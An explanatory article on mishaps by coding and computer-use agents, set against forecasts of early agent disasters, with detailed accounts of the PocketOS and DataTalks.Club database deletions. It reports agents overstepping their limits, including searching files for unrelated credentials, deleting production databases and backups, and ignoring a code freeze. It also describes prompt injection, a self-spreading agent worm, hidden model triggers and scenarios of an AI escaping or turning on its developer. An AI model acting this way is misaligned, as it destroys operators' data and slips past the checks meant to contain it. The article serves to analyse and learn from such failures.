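# Mishaps of coding and computer-use agents compared with forecasts of early agent disasters

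## What are coding and computer-use agents, and what counts as a mishap?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A coding agent edits code and runs commands on a computer or a cloud account. A computer-use agent operates websites and applications as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Unlike a chatbot that only answers in text, an agent can delete a file or place an order. Since 2024, agents have deleted companies' databases, made unapproved payments, described their own work inaccurately and entered systems their operators meant to keep them out of.

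Before and during this period, some forecasters expected early agents to be clumsy and mostly harmless, while others expected an agent to cause a disaster. The incidents therefore raise the questions of how much harm agents caused compared with the forecasts, and why they didn't cause more. People may have limited the agents' permissions, the agents may have had limited ability, or there may be another reason, such as victims recovering their data. Answering both questions requires an understanding of how agents are able to take actions, and a definition of "mishap" that excludes other kinds of AI problems.

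### How an agent works

*Building effective agents*, by Anthropic, an AI company that sells agents, describes them as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop is as simple as this description suggests. In an invented example, the owner of a small online bakery asks a coding agent to find out why confirmation emails show the wrong delivery date and fix the problem.

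The program around the model, which developers call the harness, combines the request with a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends it all to the model as one long text. The model can respond with a message to the owner or ask to use a tool. Here it asks to search the bakery's code for the words "delivery date". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole thing back. The model then asks to read one of the files, change one line and run the tests (small programs that check whether the code still works). A test fails, the harness adds the error message to the text, and the model tries something else. The loop stops when the model responds with a message, such as "I fixed the date and all tests pass," instead of a tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's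 coding agent, and notes that one request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model only writes text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. An instruction from the owner, such as "don't touch the live orders", is also only text. It makes some commands less likely but doesn't block them. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users of the coding agent Claude Code that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost when this happens. The closing message is also text that the model writes, so it may not match the commands that the harness ran.

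Computer-use agents run on the same loop, with screenshots in place of command output. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's explanation that the model looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels across or down the cursor has to move, and clicks there. A new screenshot then shows the result.

### Permissions and reach

Suppose the bakery's failing test needs an empty database, and the model requests a command that wipes the orders table. Most software businesses keep at least a production system, which customers use, and a development or test copy, where programmers can break things without affecting customers. The command is routine on the test copy, but on production it deletes the bakery's real orders. It may look the same in both cases, because the database's address is often in a separate settings file.

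An agent can reach production systems through several kinds of access. The most basic is credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program into a database or a cloud account). A coding agent that runs on a developer's own machine tends to inherit the developer's credentials. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that Claude can do anything they can do from the command line. Settings files can also give an agent access by listing commands that it may run without asking. These files can apply to one person or to a whole organisation, so a rule that one employee wrote for convenience may cover colleagues who never saw it. A computer-use agent gets similar access through a signed-in browser. If it places an order on a shop's website, the shop records the order under the customer's account, just as if the customer had placed it.

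An approval prompt shows a person the proposed command and waits for them to accept or refuse it. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of those rules allow any script in a common programming language, which Anthropic regards as practically the same as allowing every command.

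An agent's *permissions* are what people have allowed it to do, through credentials, settings and answers to prompts. Its *reach* is everything it can read, change or spend, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. The bakery's owner gave the agent permission to fix an email, but if the password to the live database is in a file on the same machine, the agent's reach includes every order the bakery has taken.

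Anthropic's internal incident log has cases where problems arose because agents could reach other people's access tokens or jobs, though nobody had decided they should. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. In another, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

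### Backups and sandboxes

A backup is a copy of data kept somewhere else. It largely determines *recoverability*, meaning how much of a loss the owner can undo and how fast. Claude Code backs up each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit in seconds. Anthropic states that these backups don't cover remote databases, online services or deployments (the step that puts new software live). Those need a backup that the owner arranged beforehand and that the agent can't reach. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents overstep their tasks, cites reports of agents that deleted production databases together with the backups.

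A sandbox is an isolated computer, or an isolated part of one, that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. If the bakery's agent worked in a sandbox with no network connection, the wipe command could not reach production, whatever address the settings file held. But useful work often requires access to things outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox may also cover less than a user assumes. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies only to the command tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

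### From suggesting code to working for hours

Early coding assistants suggested code, and the developer read it, kept or discarded it, and ran the program. Do and colleagues describe how these code generators grew into agents that navigate a project, change its files, and run commands and tests. The main releases came within two years.

Anthropic released a public test version of computer use on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described it as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the model completed 14.9% of tasks using only screenshots, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, to US subscribers on its most expensive plan. *Introducing Operator* (2025)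 says OpenAI trained it to hand control back to the user for logins and payment details and to ask for approval before submitting an order. OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025.

Coding agents developed faster. Anthropic announced Claude Code on 24 February 2025 (TestingCatalog, *Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a new hybrid reasoning AI model*), and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. In September, *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) called both tools a step change because they could run the code they wrote, correct its errors and try experiments.

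At this stage, Claude Code still needed a person's approval by default for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this prevented users from starting a large task and leaving it unattended. Auto mode, which came out on 24 March 2026 according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, has a second AI model handle most of those approvals and block actions it classifies as dangerous. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. One customer, the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for research agents that work overnight and leave finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning.

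The models could also handle longer jobs than before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length here means the hours a human expert would need, not how long the agent runs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, though the uncertainty range on the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

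### What counts as a mishap

A mishap is an event in which an agent's own action, not directed by an attacker, caused unwanted harm. The word "unwanted" excludes a deletion that a user clearly ordered and later regretted. Each of the definition's other three conditions includes some well-known AI incidents and excludes others.

The harm has to be real, meaning that some person or organisation suffered a loss. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues public reports of agent failures, codes this as *realized harm* because a real party bore the consequence. In file-management tests by Do and colleagues, the open-source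 agent smolagents, running on OpenAI's model GPT-5, deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete in 24% of cases. This shows a worrying weakness, but the files were test material and nobody lost anything. Near misses don't count as realized harm either. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training runs in progress, but auto mode stopped the commands before they ran.

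A mishap also counts only if the agent itself took the action. An engineer's vague instruction led an agent at Anthropic to delete branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. This counts because the agent issued the deletion. If a chatbot had suggested the same command and the engineer had pasted it in, the loss would be the same, but it wouldn't count because a person would have acted on advice. Kumar and colleagues record a case of the second kind from 2024, a research demonstration in which people acting on AI output downloaded a piece of software more than 30,000 times, and some companies added it to their own code. Approval prompts make the distinction somewhat less clear. A command that an agent proposed and a person approved still counts here as the agent's action, since the agent chose it and carried it out, and an acceptance rate of 97% suggests that approval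 often adds little judgment.

Finally, a mishap must be an accident, not an attack. The attack most specific to agents is *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It works because the harness puts web pages, emails and files into the same text as the user's request, so the model may follow a planted instruction as if the user had written it. A customer review on the bakery's website could contain an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data in roughly this way, although no customer is known to have been harmed. The definition excludes attacks even when they affect people, as in a 2026 demonstration from the same registry in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. It includes the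 case of an agent at Anthropic that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, because nobody had tricked the agent into doing so.

Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous actions into four groups: overeagerness, where the agent goes beyond what the user would approve in order to finish the task; honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy; prompt injection; and a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Only prompt injection does not count as a mishap, because an attacker directs the agent. Harm from a misaligned model would count, but when Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it was not seeing that cause in practice. It had tuned the feature for overeagerness and honest mistakes because its own testing had found those.

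## What did forecasters expect early agents to do?

Few forecasters gave a probability for their predictions about early agents. Most described an event and how it might happen, and some added a deadline. Only the forecasting platforms, where members of the public estimate or bet on the chance of an event, specified how much damage an event had to cause to count.

### Clumsy agents

In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT, a program by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It used the language model GPT-4 to split a goal into tasks, rank them, and carry them out with web browsing and other tools. Someone soon set up ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause mayhem and destroy humanity. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz (2023) wrote that AutoGPT had so far achieved nothing, or at most some market research. The program lost focus, got caught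 in loops and left work half-finished.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected AutoGPT and its imitators to stay so limited in the short term that they would neither cause a string of major incidents nor accomplish anything major. The useful agents would do narrow tasks using known tricks, and Microsoft and Google would keep a person in the loop. Later, he thought, businesses would feel growing pressure to give agents more authority and to let them give less weight to damage to others. Some users would do this foolishly, and incidents would cost "ascending orders of magnitudes of money". At least one would probably involve a system released widely before it was ready.

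He apologised for mostly leaving out dates. He guessed that economically important effects would begin once agents ran on something like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that model was slow to arrive. He set few firm deadlines, but he expected that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents on the internet with no way to shut them down. He gave no probabilities or damage figures.

Part of Mowshowitz's post answers Sarah Constantin, a writer who thought programs like AutoGPT would stay harmless for much longer. She agreed that a powerful, goal-driven AI would be dangerous, but thought it would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that survive a change in how it understands the world. She expected neither in the 2020s, and probably neither in the 2030s. Mowshowitz replied that a working agent would be worth so much money that people would keep tinkering until they had one. Both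 thought agents' limited abilities kept the harm small, but they disagreed about how long those limits would last.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is an AI scenario published in April 2025. Its section on mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents". In it, companies advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's spending. The agents ask the user to confirm purchases, and not many people use them. Coding agents get less public attention but make large changes on their own, sometimes saving days of work. Both kinds are unreliable, and social media fills with funny stories about tasks they bungled. In the scenario's late 2025, real deployments no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's chatbot Gemini telling a user to die. By early 2026, the leading agent resembles a scatterbrained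 employee who does well under careful management.

The passage on stumbling agents includes no probability or damage threshold, and it isn't a prediction that agents are safe. In the scenario's January 2027, a safety team finds that the newest AI might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Later that year, a successor works against the company that built it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the later part, because it mostly extends existing trends. They expected agents to be clumsy for only a year or two.

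The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected accidents to stay manageable for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but doubt that people will give a capable system enough power to cause a catastrophe before they have reason to trust it. Their example is a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the request literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that makes such mistakes would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

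Narayanan and Kapoor also list ordinary engineering methods that limit an accident once it begins. One is "least privilege", an old rule of computer security that gives a program access only to what its task requires. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because the person tends to start approving without checking, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They expect companies to adopt better controls mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, with regulation filling the gaps.

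Their forecast has no deadline or probability, and they leave out military AI. They name several ways it could fail. Competition might push companies to deploy systems too early. One company might grow so large that its mistakes affect everyone, as when a single agent controls almost every consumer device and causes "catastrophically widespread data loss". Or an agent might escape and copy itself, which they treat as a misalignment problem and consider speculative, meaning the risk may turn out to be zero. They also observe that they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Much of their case depends on adoption staying slow, because a company that gives an agent its production database in the first week skips the trial period meant to catch bad agents.

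### Early serious harm

In July 2021, before the current agents existed, Arnold and Toner argued in *AI Accidents* that the potential damage from malfunctions grows as people use machine learning more widely, and they illustrated this with hypothetical scenarios. Later forecasters named particular events and years.

The research firm Forrester made the forecast that is easiest to fulfil. Its *Predictions 2026* says that an agent deployment will cause a public breach in 2026 and that employees will lose their jobs over it, according to *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (Knowles, 2 October 2025). Forrester reasons that generative AI had already caused several data breaches, and that agents without the right guardrails may give up accuracy for speed, especially when they deal directly with customers. It attributes such breaches to a "cascade of failures"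 and considers it unfair to blame one employee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) names Paddy Harrington as the analyst behind the forecast. Forrester gave no probability and no minimum size, so a modest leak would fulfil the forecast if the public learned of it and somebody was dismissed. Such a leak would be compatible with everything in the "Stumbling Agents" passage.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year, a reference to the space shuttle NASA lost in 1986. He wrote that many people, including himself, run coding agents "practically as root" (root has full control of the computer), and that they become a little more confident this is safe each time nothing goes wrong. The worst version he could think of was a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine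 to the next. Hidden instructions would take over a developer's agent, which would add the same instructions to any software packages the developer publishes and so spread them to anyone who installs those packages.

He gave no probability or damage threshold, and he acknowledged that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack that then didn't happen. On the same podcast he predicted that the industry would solve sandboxing in 2026, which would remove much of the danger. The worm would also be an attack, so it would fulfil his prediction without counting as a mishap. But he blamed it on the habit of running agents with full control because nothing has gone wrong yet, and that habit would make an accidental wipe worse in the same way.

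The argument behind this prediction comes from *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that Willison had quoted on his blog on 10 December 2025. Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to describe how people who keep breaking a safety rule without consequences come to treat the breach as normal. Before the Challenger accident, data had shown damage to the shuttle in colder temperatures, but managers explained it away because earlier flights had succeeded. Rehberger thinks companies treat language models similarly. The output is unreliable but usually works, so they skip some checks until skipping them becomes standard practice.

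He describes two ways this could end badly. A harmless but fallible agent may make a mistake that nobody checks, or an attacker may exploit the missing checks, which he considers more dangerous. He imagines an attacker training a hidden trigger into a model so that it runs harmful code on its users' machines on certain days. Because so many products depend on a few models, one trigger could affect many companies at once. He doesn't say when this should happen or how likely it is.

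Gartner (2026), another research firm, predicted the most severe consequences. On 12 February it said that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country. Its example is a power grid that uses AI to match supply with demand. A badly configured model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions to protect the network. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster expected the cause to be a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, not an attacker. He recommended an override switch that only authorised operators can use.

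Gartner gave no probability and no minimum for the length of the shutdown or the number of people affected. The forecast is about systems that control physical equipment, and the model in the example predicts electricity demand. That model needn't be a language model, let alone an agent that edits code or uses websites. A blackout caused by such a model could therefore fulfill the forecast but provide little evidence about the agents in this history.

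### Odds on a billion-dollar accident

Forecasting platforms are the main source of numbers, although their questions were about AI in general. In August 2021 the forum post *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* asked for help with a draft question about an event "precipitated by AI" that would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2032. One commenter asked how much AI there was in MCAS, the flight-control software on a Boeing airliner blamed for more than 100 deaths. A question writer has to decide what counts as AI, since automated systems were causing deaths long before language models.

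Metaculus, a platform that combines its members' estimates, has a nearly identical question about "an event precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. To count, the event must cause "at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1B 2021 USD in economic damage". The forum post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* explains that the AI must also behave unexpectedly, so a disaster ordered by a human doesn't count, and neither does one caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI. The negligence rule could exclude many agent accidents. If a coding agent destroys a company's records using a password that somebody left unsecured, a strict judge might blame that person.

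Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, has its own version, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*. It counts each death as $10 million and adds that to the financial damage. An accident with 60 deaths and $500 million in damage would therefore count, at $1.1 billion, but would meet neither threshold on Metaculus. The Manifold question includes only direct damage caused by the AI's own decisions, actions or output. This rules out the fall of roughly $1 trillion in technology shares after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous, which one reader of the forum post asked about.

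A narrower question, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, is the most relevant to agents. It requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026 and a documented case in which an AI system acted in ways its developers didn't intend, evaded oversight or behaved autonomously in harmful ways.

| Platform | Event | Deadline | Past probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | before 2032 | 80% (about October 2025) |
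| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | before 2032 | 40% (about October 2025) |
| Manifold | AI incident worth $1 billion, at $10 million per death | end of 2026 | 34% (mid-2025), 25% (later in 2025) |
| Manifold | the same | end of 2030 | 71% (both dates) |
| Manifold | AI loss of control with over $100 million in damage | during 2026 | 22% (spring 2026) |

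Any accident that counts as the larger Metaculus event also counts as the smaller one, so subtracting the two probabilities gives the chance of an accident between the two sizes. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* used an earlier estimate of 25% for the larger event and got 55%. The same 25% appears in a forecaster's comment that Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published in October 2024. Using the 40% estimate from a year later, the chance of a middle-sized accident drops to 40%. Forecasters therefore thought an accident was more likely to reach the larger size if one happened, but they had not become more confident that one would happen.

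Manifold traders came to expect the accident later. The probability of it happening by the end of 2026 fell from 34% in the mid-2025 copy of the question to 25% in the later copy, while the probability by the end of 2030 stayed at 71%.

These numbers are all rough. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* cites a series of Manifold questions on which traders gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029, and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. These estimates are inconsistent, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had traded on most questions in the series.

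Estimates for far larger disasters often include deliberate misuse. Forecasters on one Manifold question in the same post put the chance of at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 at 32%, counting AI weapons as well as AI accidents. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) reported on a survey with similar thresholds. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The highest-rated risks included AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and cyberattacks and weapons. Most of these outcomes are very different from an agent emptying the wrong database, so the survey's figures aren't directly comparable with the incidents since 2024.

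### The typical mishap and the worst one

The forecasts conflict much less than they seem to, because they are about different kinds of events. The "Stumbling Agents" passage describes what a user would usually see, while Willison and Gartner each predicted an event that needs to happen only once, somewhere, before the deadline.

An invented calculation shows how an agent can seem safe to most developers even when a disaster somewhere is likely. Suppose a coding agent wipes something important once in every 10,000 sessions. A developer who runs 2,000 sessions a year has about an 82% chance of getting through the year without a wipe, and will probably describe the agent as clumsy but safe. If 100,000 developers work like this, they run 200 million sessions a year and can expect 20,000 wipes. Now suppose that one wipe in 10,000 causes a billion-dollar loss and the rest are much smaller. The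 expected number of billion-dollar accidents is two a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

The real rates could be very different, and the chance of a billion-dollar accident depends heavily on them. If backups and access limits cut the share of wipes that are ruinous from one in 10,000 to one in a million, that chance falls to about 2% a year. Ordinary developers wouldn't notice the difference, so someone who only watches everyday mishaps can't tell which rate is right.

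The calculation also treats each session as independent, which understates the risk of many failures at once. Thousands of users may run the same model with the same default settings, so one bad update could cause the same mistake on many machines on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for an agent that controls nearly every consumer device and Rehberger's worry about products that share a few models both concern this kind of failure.

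A forecaster can consistently believe that a major disaster is unlikely and that the expected harm is huge. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, part of a series named after the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, illustrates this with a question about how much harm an AI system would do in any three-day period up to 2027. Traders put 64% on the lowest bracket, which runs from zero to 100 deaths or $100 million, but their average forecast was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that average came from the 5% they put on the top bracket, of more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The other brackets together can't contribute more than about 6,000 deaths or $6 billion. Hardly anyone had traded on the question, so the numbers themselves mean little.

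The forecasters still disagree about what people do with permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a grid operator to test an AI on less important work before letting it disconnect a region, while Gartner expects that at least one operator won't do this well enough. Willison thinks developers already give coding agents far more access than least privilege would allow. Evidence about the permissions people grant can settle these disagreements sooner than waiting for a disaster.

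### Do small failures work as warnings?

Mowshowitz thought the arrival of AutoGPT was good news. He argued that if people used language models only to answer questions for years and then turned a very capable one into an agent, powerful agents would appear all at once, which he called an "agent overhang". Since people were clearly going to build agents anyway, he preferred that they start with weak models. He expected these early agents to fail in visible, survivable ways that would serve as "fire alarms", giving people time to correct their mistakes before stronger agents arrived.

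Others made similar arguments that spring. A commenter on *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* suggested that agents built by connecting a model to ordinary software were more likely to cause a disaster that people could contain, and that governments would then take the larger risks seriously. With another kind of agent, the first disaster might be too big to learn from. A reader of *On AutoGPT* suggested that agents would at first mainly harm people who hadn't set basic limits, such as a spending cap. When an agent harmed somebody else, heavy press coverage would put pressure on other users to run safer agents.

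Early failures can serve as warnings only if they resemble later ones closely enough to teach something and people respond by becoming more careful. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* raises a problem with the first condition. It predicts that accidents will become more severe gradually, but points out that strict rules could prevent any notable incident until an AI is capable enough to get around them. By then, the AI could probably also cause a large disaster. On this view, good safeguards could remove the small accidents that would have served as warnings. That is a poor reason to leave the safeguards off, but it means that a few years without notable incidents wouldn't be enough to show that the danger is small.

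Rehberger's essay argues against the second condition. When he wrote it, agents had already formatted hard drives, opened random issues on GitHub and wiped a production database, yet companies were still removing human checks. His explanation is that "it worked last time" persuades people more than a stranger's accident does. A run of 2,000 clean sessions is good evidence against a failure rate of one in 500, but almost no evidence against one in 10,000. The developer in the calculation above, who went a year without losing anything, has nonetheless come to believe from 2,000 sessions that the agent is safe.

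Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of experience. They expect a system to gain access to important work by doing minor work well, while Rehberger thinks that good performance makes people careless. Both can happen, depending on what the minor work tests. Low-stakes jobs will quickly reveal an agent that ignores instructions or misreads requests, but they may never reveal a rare error that does serious damage only on a live system, however long the trial lasts.

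Mowshowitz didn't assume that people would listen to the alarms either. He expected that when ARC, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, found something that everyone had earlier called a reason not to release a model, the company would add some safeguards, change the standard and release it. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* goes further, arguing that people are not prepared to make full use of even a clear warning. It compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad from a poison and don't realise that it is mercury. A near escape by an AI might teach people to be more careful if an international coalition with tight monitoring were in place, but without one they may see that something went wrong and still not know what to change.

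The two sides therefore expect different behaviour after an accident. If small failures work as warnings, we should expect people who hear about a deleted database to restrict what their own agents can reach, and to keep the restriction after the news coverage ends. If Rehberger is right, we should expect them to make a backup, perhaps add a line to the agent's instructions, and within a few months give the agent more access than it had before. Anthropic's figures on approval prompts fit both accounts. Users accept nearly all prompts and often switch them off, as Rehberger would expect, but a second model now does much of the checking, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in place of a human reviewer who tires of the task.

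## What happened when agents deleted databases and files?

Two accidents in 2026 resemble the Replit deletion of July 2025 but are easier to follow, because the owners published detailed accounts within days. Agents deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a small software company, and DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and machine learning. Both agents also deleted the backups that the owners could see, but in each case the cloud provider turned out to have another copy.

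### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a post on X on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion, and most of what is known about the agent's steps comes from him. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from the cloud provider Railway.

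The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem, without asking what to do, by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) on Railway. It needed a token to do this, so it searched the files it could read and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other command that Railway accepts from programs, including the one that deletes a volume. The agent sent that command once. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

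The volume held the production database. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the sequence of events. The agent also quoted rules from its instructions, including one against destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code. That rule didn't mention databases or Railway, and a written instruction couldn't have blocked the call.

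Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and Crane's newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing customers who had signed up in the previous three months, although they were missing from the restored database.

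Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. He wrote that every Railway token gives complete control, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agreed that the agent had found a token on Crane's machine and used it to delete a production volume, but wrote that Railway does offer narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token had access to its whole account. He conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

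The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Railway's narrower tokens mainly limit where a program can act, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token for staging alone might have prevented this deletion, but a program with a token for the production project could presumably still have deleted the database, even if the token's owner had only ever used it to change domains.

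Abdelwahab also confirmed Crane's complaint that the deletion required no confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

His account of the backups differed from Crane's. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, whether or not customers set up their own backups. The agent's command made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website. So a copy of the data apparently existed all weekend, but Crane couldn't see one and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

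On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all their data back. Railway also confirmed the restoration in an email to Live Science, reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway is the original source for all of these accounts, but Crane welcomed the recovery warmly, which he had little reason to do if it was only partial, since he had already contacted lawyers.

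The case still has a reputation as a total loss, partly because early reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) came out before the data was recovered. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also gives the 30-hour figure, which probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time since the deletion. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Computing reports that it took two days to get the missing data back. The actual harm was therefore a weekend of disrupted business and emergency work for PocketOS and its customers, and Crane didn't put a sum on it.

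### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, lost the platform that stored two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He ran it on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and managed it with Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, which lists the real servers, networks and databases it manages. Its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list. If the file is missing, Terraform acts as if nothing exists yet.

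The accident happened on the night of 26 February 2026. These are the steps according to Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*:

1. Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it. He added it to the existing one instead, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
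2. He was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, so it began creating them while he was still puzzling over the number. He stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just created, to leave production alone and to show him a list first. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive.
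4. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. The production state file replaced the nearly empty one, and Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Some duplicates were hard to delete one at a time, so the agent proposed running "destroy" as a cleaner method. Grigorev saw the proposal, thought it made sense and let the command run.

Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell what was safe to delete. The missing state file started the trouble, but on its own it would only have left Grigorev with unwanted duplicates. If the agent had run "destroy" before the archive arrived, it would have deleted only those duplicates. The command became dangerous once the correct state file was in place. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, which would have given Grigorev a last chance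 to notice the problem, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

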